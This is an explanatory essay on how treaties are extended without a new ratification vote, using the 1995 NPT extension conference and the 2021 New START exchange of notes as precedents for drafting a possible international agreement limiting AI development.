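# Extending a treaty without a new ratification vote: the precedents, the domestic rules and the drafting of an AI agreement

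## What extending a treaty involves and who has to agree

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Conventions, protocols, pacts and paired diplomatic letters can all be treaties. Some treaties run indefinitely, and others have an end date. As that date approaches, the states that joined, known as the parties, must either extend the treaty or let it lapse. Extending a treaty means prolonging it without changing its obligations. Sometimes governments can do this alone. In other cases a legislature has to vote again, as it did on the original treaty, and may reach a different result.

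An international agreement to limit AI development would probably have an end date, because the technology changes too fast for governments to set rules decades ahead. If every extension needed a new vote in each member country's legislature, a minority in one legislature could end the agreement by withholding consent, even if it had worked well.

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The UN's status record lists 118 parties, including Russia and China. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified. Much of the convention still applies to the United States as customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states generally do and accept as binding. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a UN handbook for drafters, describes the convention's rules on adopting and ending treaties as customary law in written form.

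### From negotiation to expiry

Negotiators first settle a text. Every participating state has to agree to it, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. States then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, signing does not yet commit a state to the treaty's terms, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

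The next stage is legislative consent, the approval a country's legislature gives before the government may bind the state. Each country sets its own rules. In the United States, this approval is called advice and consent, and it requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. When all 100 are present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. If ten are absent, it needs 60, and 31 can block it.

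Ratification is the formal act by which a state binds itself to a treaty. The Senate consents to the treaty and the president then ratifies it, although newspapers often write that the Senate has ratified it. The president ratifies by exchanging documents with the other side or lodging them with the depositary, the state or organisation that has custody of the treaty.

A treaty can stall between these stages. The standard example is SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the dates. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both signatories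 still had the duty not to defeat its purpose.

A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force, and the treaty itself normally sets the conditions for that. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for example, needed at least eleven ratifications or equivalent acts from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those substances in 1986. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) collects many such conditions.

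States that want to act quickly can agree on provisional application, which means applying a treaty, or an extension, before domestic approval is complete. Provisional application can last a long time. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally on 1 January 1948, and the agreement itself never entered into force. Some constitutions do not allow it. When Colombia joined the Vienna Convention, it recorded with the United Nations that its constitution does not recognise provisional application and that approving treaties is a matter for its Congress.

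No one has to act for a treaty to expire. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 500 multilateral treaties, but does not monitor their duration and takes no particular action when one lapses. Parties that want a treaty to continue have to track its expiry date themselves.

### Two questions, two bodies of law

International law determines whether a treaty extension binds the states concerned towards each other, while each country's constitution and statutes determine whether its government had the power to agree to it. A government can meet the requirements of either body of law without meeting those of the other.

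The Vienna Convention has no article on extension, so the treaty's own terms come first. Many treaties with an end date contain an extension clause, which sets out who may extend the treaty, for how long and how often. The International Coffee Agreement of 2000, a typical example from the United Nations handbook, let a council of the member states extend the agreement beyond 30 September 2007, by a special majority, for one or more periods of up to six years in total.

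If a treaty has no extension clause, the parties can still agree to extend it, but the United Nations summary of practice treats extension as a special case of amendment, so the ordinary rules on amending treaties apply. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that does not join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. An extension agreed this way could therefore bind only some of the parties. A well-drafted extension clause avoids this, because a decision taken under it can bind every party that accepted the clause at the start.

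These rules do not require a second ratification. Article 11 allows states to express consent by signature, by exchanging documents, by ratification, or by any other means they agree on. International law therefore allows two governments to agree on an extension by exchanging letters. Any requirement for a second vote usually comes from the treaty's wording or from domestic law.

Two parties to the same treaty can need different domestic approvals to extend it. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2021. Shortly before then, DuBois, Kalwani and Vaddi explained in *Extending New START Should Be Just the Beginning* (2021) that the United States needed only an exchange of diplomatic notes, while Russia needed domestic ratification.

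If a foreign minister sends a letter extending a treaty without seeking the parliamentary approval that the constitution requires, the other side can normally still rely on the letter. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties treats heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers as representing their states without further proof of authority, and Article 27 bars a state from using its internal law to justify not performing a treaty.

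Under Article 46, a state may argue that its consent to a treaty is invalid because it breached its own law only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance about the power to make treaties. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice. A breach that the country's own constitutional lawyers disagree about would hardly qualify, but a breach of an unqualified, public rule is more likely to. Costa Rica, for example, has told its treaty partners through the United Nations record that its constitution permits no form of consent without ratification by the Legislative Assembly. A partner with that notice would struggle to claim it did not know the rule.

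Under Article 45, a state can lose even a valid plea if, once aware of the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves as though it does. A government that extends a treaty improperly and then keeps performing it has therefore probably bound the state under international law, whatever its parliament or courts do at home.

### Extension and its neighbours

Amendment changes what a treaty requires. In 1972, for example, states adopted a protocol that altered the text of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. In negotiations, amendment and extension are often hard to separate, since a party asked to continue for five more years may ask for an adjustment in return. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 allowed for this by letting members review the size of their commitments before each extension took effect. Members then had to keep those commitments unchanged until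 the extension ended.

An agreement with automatic renewal might run for five years and then for five more unless a party gives notice to end it. By contrast, a treaty that needs a decision to extend it expires if the parties do nothing.

Replacement puts a new treaty in the old one's place. The Single Convention replaced a series of drug treaties dating back to 1912, ending them between its own parties. Negotiators sometimes plan for replacement from the start. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The new treaty has to go through the whole approval process again.

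Once a treaty's end date has passed, it can no longer be extended, because its extension clause lapses with it. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump called that day for a new treaty instead of prolonging the caps, as Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*. Six months later the United States and Russia still had no arms control between them, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). If they wanted the old limits back as law, they would have to make a new agreement containing them, and each government would again have to settle what approval its domestic law requires.

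### The routes to carrying on

The simplest route is a decision that the treaty itself authorises. Commodity agreements have used it for decades, usually through a council vote. According to the United Nations handbook, the committee that ran the Food Aid Convention extended it for one year in June 2002 and for two more in June 2003. In arms control, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it by a conference decision in 1995, and the United States and Russia extended New START by exchanging notes in 2021. The usual justification is advance consent, meaning that a legislature approving a treaty also approves the later decisions the treaty provides for. Not every constitution permits this, and a legislature that accepts it may attach conditions.

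If the treaty has no usable extension clause, or if domestic law requires it, the parties make a new agreement and put it to a vote. Typically they agree a short protocol that moves the end date and take it through the same stages as the original, from signature to entry into force. This takes time and gives opponents of the original treaty a second chance to defeat it, but it also allows a legislature to judge the treaty on how it has worked.

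The United States can also use an executive agreement, a binding international agreement made without the Senate's two-thirds vote. The president may base it on the office's own constitutional powers, an earlier treaty, or an ordinary act of both houses of Congress. An agreement based on such an act is called a congressional-executive agreement. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty without regard to its name, so an executive agreement can bind the United States under international law just as firmly as a treaty the Senate approved.

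Governments can also promise to follow a treaty's terms without binding themselves in law, as happened with SALT II. In 1980, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), President Carter announced that the United States would comply with the unratified treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982, President Reagan promised to do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He later accused the Soviet Union of violating its political commitment, but decided in June 1985 to continue the policy. The arrangement therefore lasted through a change of president without a Senate vote.

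New START's expiry showed the weakness of the method. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to the treaty's central limits for a year. Trump called the proposal a "good idea", but Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had sent no formal reply by the time the treaty ended. Six days after it ended, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them. Such a promise needs no legislative approval, but either government can drop it without notice.

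## Extension by conference decision: the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 5 March 1970, is the best-known treaty that governments have extended by a decision under its own terms. Parties that already had nuclear weapons (by 1995 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to pass their weapons on. Every other party promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy.

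On 11 May 1995 a conference of the parties in New York made the treaty permanent. No state had to ratify the decision, and it bound even the governments that spoke against it the same day.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty from the start. According to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), Italy, Germany and Sweden were among those that resisted because they wanted to be able to reconsider if the treaty failed to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. The negotiators settled on review conferences every five years and a single decision on the treaty's future after 25 years.

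### The wording of Article X.2

Article X.2, which governs that decision, is two sentences long. Its opening words, "Twenty-five years after the entry into force of the Treaty", set the time for a meeting rather than an end date for the treaty. The treaty stayed in force between the anniversary on 5 March 1995 and the opening of the conference on 17 April. The article has no rule for a conference that fails to decide. Bunn (1994), a former US arms control lawyer who had worked on the treaty, thought that delegates who lacked the votes might have to recess and wait for progress on a nuclear test ban.

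The article provides for "a conference", in the singular. Bunn saw a strong case that a second extension conference would be illegal, because the treaty authorises only one.

The conference had to choose between letting the treaty "continue in force indefinitely" and extending it for "an additional fixed period or periods", so it could not end the treaty immediately. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, later wrote that the parties met to decide how long the extension should be, not whether to have one (Dhanapala and Rydell 2005, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*). Opponents could still have ended the treaty indirectly by winning a majority for a very short extension.

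The decision needed "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty", which means a majority of all parties, not just those present. *The NPT Extension Conference*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory workshop paper from before the conference, put the threshold at 83 votes if the treaty had 165 parties, however many attended. An absence therefore had the same effect as a no vote. Bunn calculated that if there were 170 parties and a fifth stayed away, an option would need the support of more than 60% of those present. There turned out to be 178 parties, so the threshold was 90, and attendance was high enough that absences hardly mattered.

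### Why the decision bound every party

Each state that joined the NPT accepted Article X.2 and so agreed that a majority could later extend its obligations, even if it objected. International law therefore did not require any state to consent again in 1995.

An amendment, by contrast, first needs the approval of a majority of all the parties under Article VIII of the treaty, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections. The same combination of states must then ratify it. Even then, the amendment applies only to the states that have ratified it. Dhanapala and Rydell call these procedures "seemingly impossible".

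If the parties had needed an amendment to extend the treaty, a single nuclear-weapon state or board member could have blocked it. Even if the amendment had succeeded, the treaty might have ended for every state that had not ratified the amendment. Article X.2 avoided both problems because it gave no state a veto and kept all the parties under one treaty with one duration.

The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) decided that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". The decision has no clause on ratification or entry into force. In a companion decision, the conference asked its president to bring the results to the attention of heads of state or government, and did not mention parliaments.

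Syria, Malaysia, Lebanon and Iraq all criticized the decision on the day it was made, but none of them argued that it needed their legislatures' approval. The conference's own account of how it reached the decision does not mention a parliamentary vote in any country. Some governments may have consulted their parliaments before sending instructions to New York, but the treaty did not require it, and the conference agreed to the extension without waiting for it.

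The US Senate had consented to the treaty on 13 March 1969, by 83 votes to 15. The text before it included Article X.2, so senators could see that a majority of governments might later make the commitment permanent, and that the United States would have one vote and no veto. On the theory of advance consent, their vote covered the 1995 extension too.

How real that consent was depends on when a legislature gave it. The senators of 1969 were approving a decision 25 years away, when most of them would have left office. Other legislatures voted much closer to the conference. Bunn counted 162 parties at the end of 1993, so at least 16 more joined before the conference, and he reported that the parliaments of Belarus and Kazakhstan had by then approved membership. Legislators in those countries could judge the treaty on more than twenty years of experience and knew that the vote on its future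 was coming soon.

### The options and their legal consequences

Several lawyers studied Article X.2 before the conference. Bunn and Charles Van Doren examined the negotiating history in a 1991 study and again in *Two Options for the 1995 NPT Extension Conference Revisited* (1992). On 15 December 1994, the UN General Assembly invited the parties to submit their own interpretations for the Secretary-General to compile, according to the *General review of the legal activities of the United Nations*. The request did not seek an opinion from the UN's lawyers. The conference's final document lists eleven background papers, none of them specifically about Article X.2.

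On 27 December 1994, the South African government's international lawyers completed an analysis that has since become public, the Office of the Chief State Law Adviser's *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994). They agreed with Bunn on most points.

A single fixed period was the only option that would clearly have required a later amendment to keep the treaty in force. The treaty would have ended with that period, because it made no provision for another conference to prolong it. Some non-aligned states had suggested extending it by about two years, to press the nuclear powers to agree a test ban, and then holding another conference in 1997. Bunn warned that the treaty could expire that year, and feared that some states would start planning for nuclear weapons in the meantime in case their rivals did. The South African lawyers considered whether Article X.2 could apply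 again at the end of each period and authorise a new choice. They found this reading too broad but conceded that politics would decide the outcome.

The plural "periods" was harder to interpret. Lawyers presume that drafters add words for a purpose, but two consecutive periods of 25 years amount to the same thing as one period of 50. Bunn and Van Doren found the explanation in an Italian proposal from the original negotiations. Italy had wanted the treaty to renew automatically for successive terms, with each government free to leave at the end of a term on six months' notice. The American and Soviet drafters kept the successive periods but rejected the easy exit for individual states. Bunn concluded that the 1995 conference could order a series of periods that would follow one another automatically, and could empower a later meeting to stop the series. That meeting would not count as a second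 extension conference, because it would only halt an extension that the parties had agreed in 1995.

The South African lawyers called this a "negative" mechanism, in which the treaty continues unless a majority stops it. They thought a "positive" mechanism was also possible, in which the treaty would continue into each new period only if a majority voted for it at a review conference. With 178 parties, opponents would need 90 votes to end the treaty under the negative mechanism, while supporters would need 90 votes to keep it under the positive one, so poor attendance could be enough to end it. The positive mechanism is also harder to reconcile with the text, because a meeting that votes on whether the treaty continues closely resembles a second extension conference. The lawyers answered that if all the parties accepted this reading, it would count as their later practice in applying the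 treaty, which the Vienna Convention allows interpreters to take into account. In the same opinion, they warned against amending a treaty under the guise of interpreting it.

By the deadline of 5 May 1995, the conference had three drafts, which Rauf and Johnson (1995) describe in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*. Canada's draft, which had 103 sponsors when it was submitted, only extended the treaty indefinitely. It would never have needed an amendment because it left no later decision to take.

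Mexico's draft combined indefinite extension with recommendations for action by the parties. The conference had the power to adopt this too, as long as the recommendations were not binding. Article X.2 lets a majority decide how long the treaty lasts, but not what it requires. Turning the recommendations into treaty obligations would have required an amendment under Article VIII.

Indonesia and ten other states proposed 25-year periods that would follow one another automatically unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. On Bunn's reading, this negative mechanism meant the treaty could have continued into new periods in 2020 and 2045 without an amendment or another vote. But the treaty doesn't give a majority the power to stop the next period. That power would have rested on the 1995 decision alone, so a state that wanted the treaty to continue could have challenged it.

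Malaysia, one of the sponsors, told the conference that this plan would in effect make the treaty indefinite while giving the parties a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear powers' conduct. Bunn had recommended a similar compromise. States without nuclear weapons would have kept some of the leverage they stood to lose under a permanent treaty.

### A decision without a vote

The parties argued for months about how to vote. The Western states and Russia wanted an open ballot, arguing that governments should answer for their choices. Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the large group of mainly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, wanted a secret ballot to protect them from pressure by the great powers. When some delegates suggested voting on whether the ballot should be secret, the Western side refused because, according to the Acronym Institute, it was not sure of winning.

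On 19 April Canada began collecting signatures from sponsors for its draft. It had 65 sponsors by 1 May and reached the legal majority of 90 on 4 May, a day before the deadline. By 11 May it had 111. The Indonesian draft had 14, and Mexico had not looked for sponsors.

A majority was therefore on record before any ballot. Dhanapala did not want to rely on it alone, since a divisive vote might weaken a treaty that depends on broad cooperation. Bunn had warned that after a narrow win the losers might go home angry and even withdraw. During the signature campaign, Dhanapala brought together about 25 of the main delegations to negotiate two further documents, based on South African proposals, on disarmament and on how the parties would review the treaty. He then spent three and a half days on the wording of the extension.

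The conference decided that, "as a majority exists" among the parties for indefinite extension, the treaty would continue indefinitely. A government could let this unusual wording pass without supporting indefinite extension, because it was only accepting that more than half of the parties did. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the result as a consensus that a majority existed.

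The conference adopted its rules of procedure on 10 May, including a rule requiring a written ballot on all the proposals at once, but it never used that rule. The next day, according to the *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Dhanapala told the delegates that a majority clearly existed and a vote was unnecessary. He said he would treat all three decisions as adopted if he heard no objection, and he heard none. The sponsors of the three earlier drafts then dropped them.

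Delegates objected immediately afterwards. Malaysia's delegate said that the extension lacked the conference's consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Syria could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined the treaty. The *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995) shows that Lebanon entered a reservation that afternoon for the same reason. Iraq's delegate said that Iraq would have voted against the extension, and that the procedure did not comply with Article X.2 because the conference had not held a proper vote.

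Only Iraq's complaint challenges the legality of the decision, and it is weak. Article X.2 requires a majority of the parties but does not prescribe a ballot, and 111 governments had put their names to indefinite extension, 21 more than necessary. Iraq also had the chance to object before the decision was adopted. Lebanon's reservation does not exempt it from the result, because a state that has accepted majority decision is bound even when it disagrees.

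Accounts of the conference give slightly different numbers of states. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document Part I* (1995) lists 175 participating states, out of the 178 that were then parties. Some accounts give 174, the number that took part in the decision, because North Korea attended but announced on 9 May that it would not take part in adopting decisions. By September the treaty had 179 parties.

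Historians disagree about how freely states joined the majority. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states through arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics. Rauf and Johnson acknowledge heavy pressure from the three Western nuclear powers and Russia, but think that most states had concluded for themselves that a long-lasting treaty served their security. Rauf was not a neutral observer, since he had belonged to the Canadian delegation that collected the signatures. In the general debate, before Canada had its majority, about 80 of the 116 speakers already supported indefinite extension in some form, which suggests that pressure does not fully explain the result. The public list of sponsors cannot show how many signed freely, because many states had wanted a secret ballot for fear of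 openly defying a great power.

Pressure of this kind does not make a decision legally invalid, because the Vienna Convention's rule on the coercion of states is usually read as covering only the threat or use of force.

### The binding extension and the political promises

The conference adopted the extension as part of a package. Decision 1 strengthened the review process, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference. Decision 2 set out principles and objectives, including completion of a test ban treaty by the end of 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. Decision 3 extended the treaty. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states had made this resolution their minimum condition for not opposing the package.

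According to Rauf and Johnson, the extension is legally binding because Article X.2 gave the conference the power to make it, while Decisions 1 and 2 are politically binding. Governments have promised to act on these decisions and can expect criticism if they do not, but failing to act does not shorten the treaty's duration.

Some parties, however, thought the extension came with conditions. Iran called the outcome a conditional indefinite extension. Belize compared the nuclear powers to trustees and said that the other parties could revoke the trust if the trustees broke its terms. The Acronym Institute reports that others argued the extension depended on Decisions 1 and 2 because the conference had adopted those first.

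The records give this last argument little support. Dhanapala did put all three decisions to the conference in a single question, and the preamble of the extension decision emphasises the other two, but the sentence that extends the treaty contains no condition. Article X.2 does not clearly allow a conditional extension either, since it offers only indefinite extension or extension for fixed periods. A party that believes the nuclear powers have broken their disarmament obligation can accuse them of a breach, but it cannot claim that the treaty has therefore expired.

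Later events fit this reading. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences failed to agree on a substantive outcome (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026), and the treaty remained in force after each.

Rauf and Johnson estimate that the political promises in Decisions 1 and 2 still persuaded perhaps a third of the parties to accept indefinite extension without a vote. Those states permanently gave up their bargaining power in return for commitments that were not enforceable. Indonesia's delegate said on the day of the extension that a permanent treaty would remove the urgency from the disarmament obligation unless the parties fully carried out Decisions 1 and 2.

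### Limits of the precedent

The parties could use Article X.2 only once. They chose indefinite extension, which left nothing for a second conference to extend, so the legality of holding one has never been tested. Negotiators who expect an AI agreement to need several extensions would have to adapt the article so that it could be used more than once.

Article X.2 also did not change each party's right to withdraw. Under Article X.1, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain what those events are. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), by Bunn and Timerbaev, two of the treaty's negotiators, discusses this provision. Defeat in a procedural vote would be a weak explanation,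 but the article leaves the judgement to the withdrawing state, so a government determined to escape the majority's decision could probably have found a stronger one. North Korea had begun to withdraw in 1993, suspended the process, and declared its withdrawal in 2003.

The majority's power therefore depended partly on the minority choosing to stay in the treaty. Immediately after its criticism, Malaysia told the conference that it remained committed to the treaty. The package and the search for agreement made staying easier, which is one reason why Canada's 111 signatures, though legally sufficient, were not politically sufficient in Dhanapala's judgement.

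Finally, in 1995 a majority of the parties could have set the treaty to expire by choosing a short fixed period, but a majority can no longer end it. According to the South African lawyers, a treaty of indefinite duration ends only if all its parties withdraw or all of them agree to end it. A legislature that regrets the 1995 decision can still press its own government to withdraw.

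## Extension by exchange of notes: New START in 2021

In 1995 a majority of the parties extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty for all of them. New START had only two parties, so an extension needed the agreement of both. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the US Senate consented to ratification on 22 December 2010 and the two chambers of the Russian parliament approved it on 25 and 26 January 2011. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011.

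In 2021, ten years after New START took effect, the United States and Russia extended it by exchanging diplomatic notes, two days before it would have expired. The US Senate did not vote on the extension, but both chambers of the Russian parliament did, so its reputation for needing no new vote is accurate only for the United States.

### What Article XIV allowed

Under Article XIV, paragraph 2, New START would last ten years unless a later arms reduction agreement replaced it sooner, according to the State Department's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA* (2010). If either party raised the question of extension, the two would consider it jointly. Any extension could last no more than five years.

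The clause set no deadline for these talks. The 1991 START treaty, which New START replaced, had required its parties to meet at least a year before the end of its 15-year term to consider an extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. The parties discussed one in November 2008 but reached no agreement, and the treaty expired in December 2009. The governments left the decision on New START until the last fortnight before it was due to expire, as the clause allowed.

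The phrase "a period of no more than five years" also left some doubt about whether the parties could extend the treaty only once, for up to five years, or several times, for a total of five. This nearly mattered in October 2020, when the Trump administration proposed a one-year extension combined with a one-year freeze on all nuclear warheads. Russia accepted both, according to *Russia obtains an extension to the START-3 treaty*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The talks failed when Washington also asked for a system to verify the freeze. If they had succeeded, the two governments would have had to settle in 2021 whether they could extend the treaty again, for up to four more years.

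The Russian state news agency TASS describes the clause as allowing a single extension. The parties extended the treaty by the full five years at once, which used up all the time the clause allowed, whether in one extension or several.

### The notes of 26 January

President Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. The Russian foreign ministry signalled that day that it was ready to extend the treaty, and the White House confirmed the next day that it wanted the full five-year extension. On 26 January the American ambassador in Moscow, John Sullivan, and the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, exchanged notes.

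The State Department published the notes as the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021). In its note, the US embassy proposed extending the treaty until 5 February 2026 "in accordance with paragraph 2 of Article XIV". It also proposed that its note and the Russian reply together form an "Agreement", which would enter into force only after the parties exchanged a second set of notes confirming that they had completed "the internal procedures necessary for the entry into force of this Agreement". The Russian ministry repeated the proposal in its reply and accepted it.

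The two governments made a new international agreement solely to extend New START, although they could have recorded a joint decision under Article XIV. The choice made little practical difference in the United States, but Russian law requires a parliamentary vote on some international agreements, which can include an exchange of notes.

The phrase "internal procedures" suited both a government that needed no vote and one that needed a new law. Neither note mentions a parliament or ratification. Each government worked out what its own law required and told the other when it had finished, so neither had to examine the other's constitution. This also meant that neither side would be relying on a promise that the other had no domestic authority to make.

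The disadvantage was that the extension could take effect only when the slower side had finished, and the notes did not cover what would happen if that was after 5 February. The day before the exchange, DuBois and colleagues pointed out that Moscow could apply the extension provisionally if parliament ran late. The notes did not provide for this, so the two governments would have needed a further understanding.

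### Why Washington needed no vote

President Obama sent New START to the Senate on 13 May 2010. According to his letter, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the State Department's report included an article-by-article analysis. That analysis states that an agreement to extend the treaty under Article XIV "would not be subject to the advice and consent of the Senate".

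Senators therefore had seven months' notice that a later president could add five years without asking them. They approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds majority required. This is a clearer case of advance consent than the Senate's 1969 vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the executive had told senators in writing what they would be giving up and the extension period was short and fixed.

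The Senate could have required a vote on any extension by making it a condition of its consent. It attached 14 conditions, all binding on the president, but none deals with extension. The subject appears only in the declarations, which express the Senate's intent. One says the Senate "expects the President to consult" it before acting on extension or withdrawal, according to the full resolution printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). DuBois and colleagues call this a requirement, but the Senate made it a declaration rather than a binding condition. Antony Blinken, Biden's nominee for secretary of state, nevertheless promised at his confirmation hearing to start consulting senators almost immediately.

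The better reading is that a five-year extension used the treaty's terms and did not modify them, though opponents of the extension can cite another Senate declaration. It says that any agreement that materially changed either side's obligations, "including the time frame for implementation", should come back to the Senate for consent, and an extension does lengthen the time for which the obligations apply. But the treaty gave the parties seven years to reduce their forces, and "time frame for implementation" describes that schedule at least as well as it describes the treaty's end date. The Senate also dealt with extension under Article XIV separately, in the declaration where it asked only for consultation.

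The executive's view was open to dispute. In the Senate debate on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, an earlier US-Russian arms agreement, one senator argued that the Senate could insist on confirming any extension of a treaty, while conceding that this was an "open constitutional question" (Vote Smart's *Moscow Treaty*). The senator was almost certainly Joe Biden, who later extended New START as president without a Senate vote. The speaker mentioned teaching a Saturday course on the separation of powers at Widener University's law school, where Biden taught one for years.

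A vote would have been hard to win. Reif and Bugos (2021) reported in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* that most Republican lawmakers criticised the decision. The Senate was split 50–50, so with every senator present, at least 17 Republicans would have had to support the extension. Some would have. Todd Young of Indiana, for example, had co-sponsored a bill in 2019 calling for it. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had voted against the treaty in 2010 and complained that President Putin now had no incentive to negotiate. Reif and Bugos describe objections to the treaty itself, the length of the extension and the loss of bargaining power, but none to the absence of a vote.

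Time was short as well. The Senate had taken more than seven months to approve the original treaty, and Biden had 16 days.

### Why Moscow needed a law

Russia's 1995 federal law *On International Treaties of the Russian Federation* sets the rules. Article 1 applies the law to Russia's international treaties whatever their form or name, and expressly includes exchanges of letters or notes. Article 6 lets Russia bind itself by exchanging documents, so an exchange of notes is enough on some subjects.

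Article 15 of Russia's law on international treaties requires ratification for treaties on disarmament, international arms control and matters that affect Russia's defence capability. Under Article 14, parliament ratifies a treaty by passing a federal law. Article 15 makes no exception for an agreement that only extends a treaty parliament has already ratified.

The Russian procedure has several steps:

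- The president submits the agreement to the State Duma, the lower house, with the reasons for ratifying it, an assessment of whether it is consistent with Russian law and an estimate of its financial consequences.
- The Duma's committees discuss it, and the Duma votes.
- The Federation Council, the upper house, must then consider the law.
- The president signs the law and, on the strength of it, signs a separate instrument of ratification.

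The official descriptions of the 2021 bill match these rules. The bill's explanatory note, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Putin Submits Bill to Extend New START by 5 Years* (2021), says Russia and the United States "reached an agreement" on the extension on 26 January. An official summary of the law, in the Russian Embassy in the USA's *President of Russia Vladimir Putin signed the Federal Law* (2021), describes the law's subject as the agreement concluded that day "in the form of an exchange of notes". Parliament was therefore ratifying the new agreement, not re-ratifying the 2010 treaty. The summary adds that the extension would need no extra money from the federal budget, the kind of estimate the 1995 law requires.

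Under Russia's 1995 law, the subject of an agreement determines whether it needs ratification, even if parliament foresaw the agreement in an earlier vote. The Russian parliament's vote in January 2011 therefore did not settle whether the extension needed ratification, although parliament, like the Senate, had approved a treaty that contained Article XIV. On the theory of advance consent, that vote might have covered the extension.

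Parliament did not try to give such consent in 2011 either. Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution* reproduces the State Department's translation of the ratification law as it stood at second reading. The draft required yearly reports to parliament and listed events that might justify withdrawal, including American missile defences strong enough to weaken Russia's deterrent significantly. It did not mention extension. Because a ratification law is itself a federal law, parliament might have been able to write an exception into it, but that possibility remained untested.

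### The warnings and the timetable

Before the extension, Russian officials had warned that parliament might need weeks or months to act, according to Reif and Bugos. The treaty had only 16 days left when Biden took office, so a delay of even a few weeks would have missed the deadline.

The warnings gave both governments a reason to settle the terms at once, since bargaining right up to 5 February would have been risky. After Biden and Putin first spoke by phone on 26 January, the White House said that their teams would "work urgently" to finish by the deadline. It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed to this urgency. Biden had already supported an extension during the election campaign, and Russia had long wanted five years without conditions, so there was little left to negotiate. A new president who wanted different terms would have been under more pressure.

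Putin submitted the bill on the same day as the notes, and it appeared on the Duma's website that evening. The next day, 27 January, the Duma's international affairs committee met by video link, unanimously recommended ratification and asked the Duma to take the bill first on that day's agenda (State Duma Committee on International Affairs' *Meeting of the Committee on International Affairs January 27, 2021* (2021)). The Duma approved it by 399 votes to none, with no abstentions (Arab News' *Russian parliament’s lower house ratifies New START treaty extension* (2021)). The Federation Council approved it the same day.

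Putin signed the law on 29 January, and it took effect on official publication, according to TASS's *Putin signs bill on extending New START into law* (2021). On 3 February, eight days after the process began, the two governments exchanged the confirming notes and the extension entered into force.

The officials were right that parliament had to approve the extension, but it needed less time than they had warned. The 1995 law sets no minimum interval between the committee stage and the votes, so the pace depended on politics. OSW describes the ratification as happening at record speed. It thinks the Kremlin wanted the extension because it feared an expensive arms race and valued the treaty as recognition of Russia's equal standing with the United States.

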